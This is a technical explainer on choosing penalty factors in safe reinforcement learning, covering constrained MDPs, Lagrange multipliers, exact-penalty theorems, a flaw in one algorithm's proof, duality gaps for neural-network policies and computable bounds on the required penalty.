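# The penalty factor in safe reinforcement learning: how large it must be and why large values cause instability

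## What is a penalty factor, and why is it hard to choose?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that controls a robot or a vehicle, say) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or falls, within bounds. A common approach is to subtract a penalty for harm from the agent's reward and then train it as usual. The penalty factor sets how much is subtracted for each unit of harm. If the factor is too small, the agent can still earn more by causing harm than by avoiding it. If the factor is far too large, the agent learns slowly or erratically, or becomes so cautious that it does little of its task.

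OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning research, explains the penalty with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine before training, the number of collisions depends on which behavior earns the most money after fines. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate, but then a person or an algorithm has to find the fine that produces it.

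### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state; in current work it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

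J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over many runs, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, while with γ = 0.9 it keeps almost none. A crash penalty is a negative reward, so discounting also shrinks it if the crash comes long after the mistake that caused it.

Three further functions measure how good a state or action is under a given policy. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Policy-gradient methods, which include most of the algorithms in this field, adjust the network so that actions with a positive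 advantage become more likely. These methods optimise a surrogate objective, an approximation to the true objective that they estimate from data gathered with the previous policy.

### The constraint and its price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a cost c to each step alongside the reward, for instance 1 when a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The expected cost C(π) has the same form as the return, with costs in place of rewards, and the designer chooses a limit d. The problem becomes:

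maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard formalism for safe exploration, arguing that safety requirements should stay separate from the measure of task performance. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can exceed it in some runs and still satisfy it if other runs fall far enough below.

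A minimal example has one state and one decision. The agent takes a risky action with probability θ and a harmless one otherwise. The risky action brings reward 1 and cost 1, and the harmless action brings neither, so the expected return and expected cost are both θ. If the expected cost can be at most 0.1, the constrained optimum is θ = 0.1. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works through a nearly identical problem with discounting and arrives at the same θ. The optimal policy is randomised, since the agent takes the risk one time in ten. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a limit on expected cost can make randomness necessary.

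Many proofs also require a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by at least some margin ξ > 0. The existence of such a policy is called Slater's condition, and Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explicitly assume it for their algorithm in *CSPO*. In the one-state example, the policy θ = 0 is strictly safe, with a margin of 0.1.

The classical way to handle a constraint is to put a price on it. The Lagrangian combines return and cost in a single expression:

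L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The nonnegative number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Its best value, λ*, is the rate at which the best achievable return rises as the limit loosens. In the one-state example, moving the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the best return from 0.1 to 0.11, so λ* = 1. On a plot of the best return against the permitted cost, λ* is the slope of the curve at the limit d. If the slope is steep, tightening the limit slightly lowers the best return a lot. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best multiplier differs greatly from task to task, and they cite an earlier judgement that identifying it "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". It is hard to identify because the curve is defined by the returns of optimal policies, which nobody has before training.

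### One penalty for a budget, another for a prohibition

Two different charges go by the name of penalty, and they express different requirements. The first applies to expected cost above the limit:

J(π) − κ · max(0, C(π) − d)

This κ is the penalty factor in the strict sense. The maximum makes the penalty zero for every policy that causes no more than d units of harm on average, and each unit of cost above that limit subtracts κ from the objective. By contrast, the Lagrangian's bracket turns negative below the limit, which rewards the agent for incurring less cost than the limit allows. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced P3O, an algorithm that applies the κ formula to the surrogate objective at each policy update.

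The second charge goes into the reward itself. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it loses a fixed amount p, the failure penalty:

r − p · 1{state is unsafe}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Massiani and colleagues study this penalty and require that the agent never fail from any state in which failure is still avoidable. The requirement is limited to those states because in some others failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such states irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, and give the example of a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but is too fast and too close to stop. The time to failure is the largest number of steps that can pass between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. The penalty has to deter the agent from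 the mistake that makes failure unavoidable, even though it may be applied only after that delay.

Massiani and colleagues point out that the prohibition is formally a special case of the CMDP, in which the cost is the discounted probability of failure and the limit is zero. When the limit is above zero, the failure penalty is no longer adequate, as the one-state example shows. If the risky action counts as the failure, the objective is θ − pθ, or θ(1 − p). For p below 1, the agent does best by always taking the risk (θ = 1), and for p above 1, it does best by never taking it (θ = 0). At p = 1, every θ scores the same, so no value of p makes θ = 0.1 the unique optimum. A penalty on only the cost above the limit does make it the unique optimum when κ = 2, since θ = 0.1 then scores 0.1, while never taking the risk scores 0 and always taking it scores 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8.

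A failure penalty is part of the reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it without modification. The penalty on excess cost depends on C(π), an average over everything the policy does, so the algorithm has to estimate C(π) separately and compare the estimate with d.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups P3O with a method called PPOCost as penalty-based alternatives, but PPOCost trains on the reward r − β′c with a fixed coefficient β′. This formula has no cost limit, so it penalizes every unit of cost, including units that a budget would have allowed. When the cost only marks entry into an unsafe state, the term β′c amounts to a failure penalty.

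### Why neither a small nor a large charge is safe to assume

A penalty sets how much reward offsets a given harm, and an agent that maximises the total will cause the harm whenever it gains more reward than that. Suppose the car in OpenAI's illustration gets a reward of 1 per trip and a penalty of 100 per collision. If it crashes once in 150 trips, its total is 50, which is higher than the 0 it would get by staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and introduced a check for this problem. The check finds the level of risk at which a reward function scores taking the risk and declining it equally, then compares that level with what people would accept. A majority of the published reward functions failed. Penalties on expected cost have the same problem. In the one-state example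 with κ = 0.5, always taking the risky action scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, more than five times the score of the constrained optimum.

A penalty large enough that causing harm never increases total reward can also stop the agent from learning. Early in training, the same car may crash once in 50 trips, which leaves it with a net reward of −50. On that evidence, parking is the better policy, and a car that stays parked never learns to drive well enough to make the trips worthwhile. Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder problem, in which the agent still learns but takes longer to settle on a policy. Belouadah and colleagues add that large factors can amplify the noise in the gradient estimates used for learning.

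The smallest sufficient penalty factor lies somewhere between the two and depends on the scale of the rewards and costs. If the reward in the one-state example is multiplied by ten, the smallest sufficient factor rises from 1 to 10. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent explores as widely as it can while avoiding holes. When the cost of a hole was lowered, a larger penalty parameter was needed to get similar behaviour. The size of a failure penalty also depends on the environment's dynamics and the discount factor. If a crash happens 20 steps after the decisive mistake and γ = 0.9, the penalty has only 12% of its nominal weight when the agent makes the mistake, so it must be about eight times as large as a penalty that takes effect immediately.

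The designer picks the reward function and the discount factor but usually does not know the dynamics, since reinforcement learning is most useful where nobody has a good model of them. Even a designer who knew the dynamics would have to work out the best return at the limit, which is the problem the training is meant to solve. According to Ray and colleagues, nothing the designer can check before running the algorithm shows which trade-off parameter will produce a desired level of safety.

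The right value can also change during training. P3O solves a new constrained problem at every update, and Zhang and colleagues note that the magnitudes involved vary with the current policy as well as the task. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar problem with a related quantity, the scale of an extra cost added where the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. A scale that suits one environment, task or stage of training may not suit another.

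Experimenters often respond by trying values that are far apart. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two versions of its comparison agents, one with a failure penalty of 1 and the other with 1,000, and kept all other settings the same.

### Two meanings of "lower bound"

A designer who cannot find the right penalty factor by trial might look for a theorem that gives it. Several papers prove that every penalty above some value K gives the constrained solution. Calling K a "lower bound on the penalty factor" is ambiguous, and the values implied by the phrase's two readings can differ by orders of magnitude.

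K can mean the threshold penalty, which is the smallest value above which every penalty gives the constrained solution. In the one-state example, the threshold for κ is 1, because each unit of excess cost earns exactly one unit of reward. K can also mean a sufficient bound, which is any value proved to be at or above the threshold. Such a proof guarantees that every penalty above K works, but smaller penalties may work too. In the same example, a proof that every κ above 10 works would be correct, even though its K would be ten times the threshold.

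Zhang and colleagues give a condition close to the first reading. Their κ must be at least as large as the greatest Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. This requirement is sharp, but they describe the multiplier as unknown. Thomas and colleagues give a formula of the second sort, for a penalty that the agent pays at every step after failure. The formula uses only the smallest and largest possible rewards, the discount factor and the time to failure. Their proof compares the best possible unsafe course, which earns the maximum reward at every step until failure, with the worst possible safe course, which earns the minimum reward forever. Few real tasks contain both extremes, so the true threshold will often be lower.

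Massiani and colleagues describe one formula in two ways. Their theorem introduces it as a threshold penalty, while their discussion calls it an "upper bound for the minimum penalty". Only the second description is accurate in general, although the bound equals the minimum in one of their worked examples. They also state that computing the true minimum is often impossible.

Massiani and colleagues prove that raising the failure penalty past the threshold leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. In practice, they still expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, because a very large one can impair exploration and make the problem harder to solve numerically. A sufficient bound far above the threshold may therefore be of little use as a setting, even though its guarantee holds.

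Some practitioners choose the penalty factor without a bound. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses κ = 5 for all its tasks and reports that this worked well. It also acknowledges that the largest multiplier could not be estimated, and there is no proof that 5 exceeds the threshold in any of those tasks.

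## When does a finite penalty give the same answer as the constraint?

A finite penalty on excess cost gives exactly the constrained solution when the penalty factor κ is larger than the Lagrange multiplier λ* and the constrained optimum also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. The second condition gets less attention, and it can fail for neural-network policies.

Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalties to papers that Eremin published in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. Both extended the big-M method of linear programming, in which the modeller penalises any violation with a very large coefficient M so that the solver drives the violation to zero. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, generalised Zangwill's theorem and expressed the required penalty factor in terms of the multipliers. Zhang and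 colleagues believe that P3O was the first method to use exact penalties in constrained policy optimisation.

### The theorem and its proof

Write the penalised objective as

P_κ(π) = J(π) − κ · max(0, C(π) − d)

Suppose that π* solves the constrained problem and that some number λ* ≥ 0 meets two conditions:

1. π* maximises the Lagrangian L(π, λ*) over all policies.
2. λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0, so either π* uses up the whole limit or the price of the constraint is zero. This is complementary slackness.

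Then for every κ > λ*, the policies that maximise P_κ are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

To prove it, take any policy π that exceeds the limit, so that C(π) − d is positive. Since κ > λ*, replacing κ with λ* makes the penalty smaller and the score higher:

P_κ(π) = J(π) − κ(C(π) − d) < J(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) = L(π, λ*)

Condition 1 gives L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*). By condition 2, the λ* term vanishes at π*, so L(π*, λ*) = J(π*). Because π* stays within the limit, it has no penalty, and J(π*) = P_κ(π*). Therefore P_κ(π) < P_κ(π*), so no policy that exceeds the limit maximises P_κ. For the remaining policies, the penalty is zero and P_κ equals the return, so the best of them are the solutions of the constrained problem. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives essentially this proof in an appendix, for convex problems that have a strictly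 feasible point.

With several constraints, the required factor depends on how the penalty combines the excesses. If it adds them up, κ only has to exceed the largest multiplier, because λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂ is never more than the larger λ times (e₁ + e₂). If it counts only the largest excess, κ has to exceed the sum of the multipliers. With multipliers of 1 and 3, κ must be above 3 in the first case and above 4 in the second. Han and Mangasarian prove the general rule that κ must exceed the norm of the multipliers that is dual to the norm used to measure the violation.

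A problem can also have more than one valid λ*. On the plot of best return against permitted cost, λ* is the slope at the limit. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, this curve is made of straight segments that meet at corners. Suppose a corner falls at the limit, and the best return rises by 10 per unit of cost before it and by 1 per unit after it. Every λ* from 1 to 10 then meets both conditions. The threshold penalty is 1, because exceeding the limit adds at most 1 to the return per unit of cost. A designer who computed λ* = 10 would have a sufficient bound ten times larger than the threshold.

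### Four penalties on one problem

The one-state example, with return θ, cost θ and a limit of 0.1, is simple enough to solve by hand under each of the common penalties.

| Penalty | Objective to maximise | Best θ |
|---|---|---|
| Excess cost, factor κ | θ − κ · max(0, θ − 0.1) | 1 if κ < 1; anything from 0.1 to 1 if κ = 1; 0.1 if κ > 1 |
| Quadratic, weight β | θ − β · max(0, θ − 0.1)² | 0.1 + 1/(2β), for β ≥ 5/9 |
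| Log barrier, sharpness t | θ + (1/t) · log(0.1 − θ) | 0.1 − 1/t, for t ≥ 10 |
| Plain charge, price p | θ − pθ | 1 if p < 1; anything from 0 to 1 if p = 1; 0 if p > 1 |

With the excess-cost penalty, the objective has slope 1 up to the limit and slope 1 − κ beyond it. When κ is greater than 1, the objective falls beyond the limit, so the peak stays at 0.1 however large κ is.

No finite β makes the quadratic penalty give the same answer as the constraint. With β = 5 the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.2, twice the limit; with β = 50 the probability is 0.11, and with β = 500 it is 0.101. The penalty for exceeding the limit by e is βe², so its slope is 2βe, which is zero at the limit. The reward still rises there by 1 per unit of excess, so the agent gains by going slightly over and stops only where 2βe = 1. The same holds for any penalty that is zero within the limit and smooth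 across it. Its slope at the limit must be zero, so it cannot stop an agent that gains reward by exceeding the limit. An exact penalty therefore needs a kink at the limit. Han and Mangasarian build this into their definition by requiring a positive slope at zero violation, and they point out that adding a linear term to the quadratic penalty makes it exact.

They also mention an exception for linear programs, which they credit to Bertsekas. The one-state example is a linear program and its quadratic solution overshoots the limit, so the exception cannot mean that the quadratic penalty gives the correct policy. It does give the correct multiplier, because twice β times the excess equals 1, which is λ*, for every β in the table's range. A designer could solve the quadratic problem once, calculate λ* from the excess, and then set κ slightly above λ*.

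The log barrier, by contrast, keeps the agent away from costs that the limit permits, because it grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. At t = 20 the best θ is 0.05 and the agent gives up half of the available return, while at t = 1,000 it gives up 1%. Milosevic and colleagues call this a bias, since adding the barrier changes the problem's solutions. The barrier is also undefined at or above the limit, and Zhang and colleagues object that a method using it must start from a policy that is already safe.

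*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* uses a quadratic penalty because its convergence proof needs smoothness. As a result, its guarantee allows a constraint violation of up to ε. For problems with a non-smooth objective or constraint, the paper favours the max(0, ·) form.

The plain charge is the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, apart from a constant. Because of the tie at p = λ* = 1, knowing the right multiplier is not enough to recover the right policy. The excess-cost penalty breaks the tie once κ > λ*, because it then subtracts more for excess cost than the policy can gain in reward from that excess, and it still adds nothing for reducing cost below the limit.

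### Strictly larger, or at least as large?

P3O does not optimise P_κ directly. At update k it looks for a policy that maximises

E[ u·A_R ] − κ · max(0, E[ u·A_C ] + (1 − γ)(C(π_k) − d))

Here π_k is the current policy, A_R and A_C are its advantages for reward and cost, and u is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the current one. The expression inside the maximum is 1 − γ times the predicted amount by which the new policy's cost will exceed the limit.

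The prediction is exact if the expectations are taken over the states that the new policy would visit. Zhang and colleagues prove in their supplement that E[u·A_R] then equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_k)), and that the same identity holds for cost. Substituting both shows that the objective equals (1 − γ)P_κ(π) minus a constant. Each update would then be the full constrained problem again, with the same λ*. But the algorithm can't sample states from a policy it hasn't computed yet, so it uses states from the current policy and keeps u close to 1 by clipping. As a result, each update solves a slightly different problem with a different multiplier. The paper bounds the error from using the current policy's states, and that bound grows with κ.

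P3O claims in Theorem 1 that, for the ideal form, the penalised and constrained problems have the same set of optimal solutions when κ is at least the greatest multiplier. The one-state example contradicts this at κ = 1. The only solution to the constrained problem is θ = 0.1, but every θ from 0.1 to 1 solves the penalised problem, including the policy that always takes the risk and incurs ten times the permitted cost.

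The error is in the second half of the proof. The first half correctly shows that π* maximises P_κ whenever κ ≥ λ*. The second half supposes that some other maximiser π′ exceeds the limit and tries to derive a contradiction. Written for a maximisation problem with one constraint, its inequalities are:

P_κ(π*) = L(π*, λ*) ≥ L(π′, λ*) ≥ P_κ(π′)

The proof ends there with a claimed contradiction, but the inequalities show only that π* scores at least as well as π′, which is possible if they tie. When κ > λ*, the last inequality becomes strict, because π′ has positive excess cost and κ penalizes it more heavily than λ* would. π* then scores strictly better than π′, which gives the contradiction the proof needs.

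Older papers correctly distinguish a penalty factor equal to the bound from one strictly above it. Burke cites a theorem by Clarke in which a factor equal to the bound keeps the constrained solution optimal, but a strictly larger one is needed to rule out optima outside the permitted set. For the convex case, Han and Mangasarian allow equality, but they claim only that the constrained solution minimises their penalty function, which is true. In reinforcement learning, a looser version that requires only a factor at least equal to the bound has spread. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state it without proof for arbitrary objective and constraint functions in *SafeRL-Kit*, a benchmark for safe driving. Milosevic and colleagues require strict inequality in their appendix but write "at least" in their main text. P3O's discussion of how to tune κ gives the correct condition, a value "larger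 than the unknown greatest Lagrange multiplier".

The slip matters even though nobody is likely to set κ to exactly λ* by accident, because the wrong policies still score almost as well as the constrained optimum when κ is just above λ*. At κ = 1.01, the constrained optimum scores 0.1 and always taking the risk scores 0.091. An agent that estimates these scores from noisy samples could easily rank them in the wrong order.

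### When the optimum does not maximise the Lagrangian

P3O's proof has another gap, which a slightly larger κ does not close. The proof needs condition 1, that the constrained optimum is the best policy under the Lagrangian, and derives it from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Besides complementary slackness, these require that the point satisfies the limit, that the multiplier is not negative, and that the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero. If the Lagrangian is concave, a point with zero gradient is a global maximum. Otherwise it may be only a local maximum, a saddle point or a minimum.

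A small extension of the one-state example shows the worst case. The agent makes two decisions in a row, and each risky action has a cost of ½. It gets a reward of 1 only if it takes the risk both times, and there is no discounting. Suppose the policy receives the same input at both decisions, so it takes the risk with the same probability θ each time. The expected cost is still θ, but the expected return is θ². With a cost limit of 0.1, the best permitted policy is θ = 0.1, with an expected return of 0.01.

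The return has slope 2θ = 0.2 at the constrained optimum θ = 0.1, so λ = 0.2 satisfies the KKT conditions. The Lagrangian is then θ² − 0.2(θ − 0.1), which equals 0.01 at θ = 0.1, 0.02 at θ = 0 and 0.82 at θ = 1. For the penalty to give the same answer as the constraint, θ = 0.1 would have to maximise the Lagrangian, but θ = 0.1 is its minimum.

A penalty factor chosen from this multiplier therefore fails. With κ = 0.5, well above 0.2, the constrained optimum scores 0.01, while always taking the risk scores 0.55, as in the one-state example. The threshold penalty is 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, because moving from θ = 0.1 to θ = 1 gains 0.99 and adds 0.9 of excess cost.

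The KKT multiplier gives only a local guarantee. With κ = 0.5, the penalised objective slopes downward from θ = 0.1 to θ = 0.25 and upward after that. A learner that follows the gradient from θ = 0.2 will settle at the constrained optimum, and one that starts from θ = 0.3 will climb to θ = 1. For nonconvex problems, Han and Mangasarian claim only that, under a second-order condition, any factor above their bound makes the constrained solution a strict local optimum of the penalised problem. In their formal proposition, at least, Belouadah and colleagues likewise show only that the constrained problem has the same KKT solutions with and without the extra term that their algorithm CSPO adds.

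The two-step problem still has a finite exact penalty, but it is larger than the problem's KKT multiplier suggests. Whether a finite factor exists depends on calmness, which roughly means that loosening the limit by a small amount u can raise the best return by at most some constant times u. Burke proves that calmness at a solution is equivalent to the existence of a finite factor that makes the solution a local optimum of the penalised problem. If the return instead grew like the square root of the excess cost, the gain per unit of excess would grow without bound as the excess approached zero, so no finite κ would be large enough to prevent a violation. Such cases are rare because, under mild assumptions, a problem that is not calm at one limit is calm at almost every nearby limit.

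Calmness is hard to check directly, so researchers usually rely on constraint qualifications, which are conditions on the constraints themselves. Slater's condition is one such qualification for convex problems. *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions* (Bertsekas and Koksal, 2000) introduces a more general property, pseudonormality, that connects the classical qualifications to exact penalties.

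### Convexity in a different set of variables

The return of a CMDP is not a concave function of the policy, even when any policy is allowed. In the two-step problem, always taking the risk gives a return of 1 and never taking it gives 0. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives θ = ½, whose return is ¼, less than the average return of ½. Condition 1 therefore looks doubtful for CMDPs in general.

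A change of variables rescues it. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. The set of occupancy measures that policies can produce is convex, so any average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total ρ of all actions in s. In the two-step problem, averaging the occupancy measures of "always" and "never" produces a policy that earns ½. It takes the first risk half of the time and the second risk only if it took the first.

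*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this to show that the curve of best return against permitted cost is concave. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two cost limits gives a policy with the average of their costs and the average of their returns. This policy meets the average limit, so the best return at that limit is at least the average of the two best returns.

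For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. A policy within the limit has a Lagrangian value at least as high as its return, so D(λ) is at least J(π*). The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of D(λ) and J(π*). Paternain and colleagues' main theorem is that this gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and a strictly safe policy exists. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same result to argue that the lack of concavity in the policy is not an obstacle.

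Both conditions of the exact-penalty theorem follow in one line. If λ* is the multiplier at which D is smallest and the gap is zero, then

J(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = J(π*) + λ*(d − C(π*)) ≥ J(π*)

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. The first inequality then gives condition 1, because π* maximizes the Lagrangian, and the second gives condition 2. P3O's theorem is therefore true over all possible policies when κ > λ*, although the KKT conditions in its proof do not establish it. With finitely many states and actions, the problem in ρ is a linear program, so linear-programming duality gives a λ* even without a strictly safe policy.

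The surrogate that P3O optimises is convex because, with the states fixed to those of the current policy, both expectations are linear in the new policy's action probabilities. Milosevic and colleagues use this kind of convexity to justify the exact penalty in their algorithm, C3PO.

### What a neural network gives up

These results assume that the agent can adopt any policy. An agent that must use a single θ for both decisions cannot, and it loses most of the return as a result. An agent that can tell the two decisions apart would take the first risk with probability 0.1 and then always take the second, for a cost of 0.1 and a return of 0.1. Its multiplier and its threshold are both 1. With a single θ, the return is 0.01 and the penalty factor must be above 1.1. The duality gap is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, where 0.1 is the smallest value of D(λ) over the restricted policies.

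A neural network restricts the agent less severely. Paternain and colleagues measure the restriction by a number ε, chosen so that for any policy the network can come within a total difference of ε in the action probabilities of every state. For one constraint, they show that the smallest value of the network's dual function lies below the best unrestricted return by at most

(B₀ + λ_ε · B) · ε/(1 − γ)

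B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a limit that is tighter by B·ε/(1 − γ). If B₀, B and λ_ε are all 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 2, while the return cannot exceed 100. If no policy can meet the tighter limit, λ_ε is infinite and the bound doesn't restrict the shortfall.

The paper's conclusion that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network holds for the dual value, but there may not be a single network that respects the limit and achieves that value. In the two-step problem, the restricted class has a dual value of 0.1, equal to the best unrestricted return, but its best permitted policy has a return of only 0.01. The value of 0.1 comes from choosing θ at random for each episode, with θ = 1 a tenth of the time and θ = 0 otherwise, so an engineer who deploys one set of network weights does not get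 it.

Paternain and colleagues also tested how coarse policies affect the duality gap. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the agent could choose its action separately in every cell and they maximised the Lagrangian exactly, the gap effectively vanished. It closed more slowly when they used single policy-gradient steps instead. They then forced groups of neighbouring cells to share one set of action probabilities. The gap widened as the groups grew, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful route.

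Networks for continuous control usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they cannot approximate every policy however large they are, as the same paper acknowledges. For example, a robot that should pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half needs a distribution with two peaks. With a single bell curve, the most likely action is the middle one, which takes the robot straight at the obstacle.

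For finite problems, a softmax policy with a separate parameter for nearly every state and action avoids this. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* proves that such policies come arbitrarily close to every stationary policy, including deterministic ones, and that, while the parameters stay within fixed bounds, each occupancy measure corresponds to only one setting of them and varies with it in a controlled way. The problem is nonconvex in the parameters, but this correspondence lets the paper use its convexity over occupancy measures, called hidden convexity, to prove a global guarantee for a gradient method. A network that shares its weights across states generally has no such correspondence, because an update meant for one state also changes the action probabilities in others, just as the single θ tied the two decisions together.

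## Can a sufficient penalty for a limit on expected cost be computed in advance?

A designer can compute a sufficient penalty factor before training from the margin and return of one strictly safe policy and a bound on the best achievable return. This factor is often far above the threshold penalty, and its guarantee is weaker for a neural network than for an agent that can adopt any policy.

### The margin bound

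A penalty on excess cost is exact when κ is greater than λ*, so any upper bound on λ* is a sufficient bound for κ. Let π̃ be a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is at most d − ξ. When the duality gap is zero, J(π*) is the highest value that the Lagrangian takes at λ*, so π̃ cannot score more than that:

J(π*) ≥ L(π̃, λ*) = J(π̃) + λ*(d − C(π̃)) ≥ J(π̃) + λ*ξ

Rearranging gives the bound:

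λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π̃)) / ξ

On the plot of best return against permitted cost, the straight line from the safe policy to the constrained optimum has a slope no greater than the right-hand side. The curve is concave, so its slope at the cost limit is no greater than the line's.

A designer who knows neither return can replace the numerator with the whole range of possible returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this crude bound is 1/((1 − γ)ξ). It equals 100 for γ = 0.99 and a margin ξ of 1. If each step costs at most 1, the expected cost can also reach 100, so this margin is only 1% of its range. When the margin is a fixed fraction of that range, the crude bound doesn't depend on γ, and a margin of 10% gives a bound of 10.

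In the one-state example, returns range from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.1. Any θ below 0.1 can serve as the safe policy:

| Safe policy | Margin ξ | Bound from actual returns | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.1 | (0.1 − 0)/0.1 = 1 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| θ = 0.09 | 0.01 | (0.1 − 0.09)/0.01 = 1 | 1/0.01 = 100 |
| θ = 0.099 | 0.001 | (0.1 − 0.099)/0.001 = 1 | 1/0.001 = 1,000 |

The bound gives the exact threshold when computed from the actual returns, because return increases linearly with cost. The crude form allows for a safe policy that earns nothing and an optimum that earns the maximum, so it becomes looser as the safe policy approaches the limit. A bound computed from measured returns also becomes less reliable near the limit, because dividing by the margin ξ magnifies any measurement error. An error of 0.01 in the difference between the returns changes the bound by 0.1 when the margin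 is 0.1, and by 10 when the margin is 0.001.

The factor κ should be far enough above λ* to keep the excess cost small even when the policy is only nearly optimal. If a policy scores within ε of the best penalised objective, its cost exceeds the limit by at most ε/(κ − λ*), because its return can exceed J(π*) by at most λ* times the excess, while the penalty subtracts κ times the excess. In the one-state example with κ = 1.01, always taking the risk scores only 0.009 below the optimum. The bound is then 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, which is exactly that policy's excess. With κ = 2, a policy within 0.009 of the optimum exceeds the limit by at most 0.009. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* uses the same inequality in its analysis of the exact penalty and requires κ to be at least 2λ* + 2.

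### What the designer has to know

The margin usually has to be estimated from data. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of a collision per episode, and a cautious policy collides in 5 of 100 test episodes. The estimated margin is 0.05, but the standard error of the collision rate is about 0.022, so a designer can be 95% confident only that the margin is at least about 0.014. If returns range from 0 to 1, using this smaller margin raises the crude bound from 20 to about 70. With 1,000 episodes and the same collision rate, the bound would be about 26.

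*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) builds this kind of allowance into the bound. It studies how to fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses. The goal is to maximize one reward while staying close to a reference policy and keeping the average of a second reward above a minimum. The problem has one step, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The learner estimates both rewards from the comparisons, with errors of at most ε₁ and ε₂ at a chosen confidence level. To find a safe policy, it picks the response with the highest estimated second reward for every prompt. If that policy's estimated average is still above the minimum after a deduction for estimation error, then a strictly safe policy exists, at the chosen confidence level.

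Latham and Moharrami also replace the unknown J(π*) with the best objective that any policy could reach without the constraint. That value can only be higher, so the bound remains valid. With estimated rewards, it becomes

λ* ≤ (estimated difference in objective + 2ε₁) / (estimated margin − ε₂)

If the estimated difference is 0.5, the estimated margin is 0.2 and both errors are 0.1, the bound is 0.7/0.1 = 7. Without errors, the same estimates would give 2.5. The unconstrained optimum has a closed formula in that setting, but in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer would have to train an unconstrained agent to estimate it. If that agent fell short of the true optimum, the computed bound could be too small.

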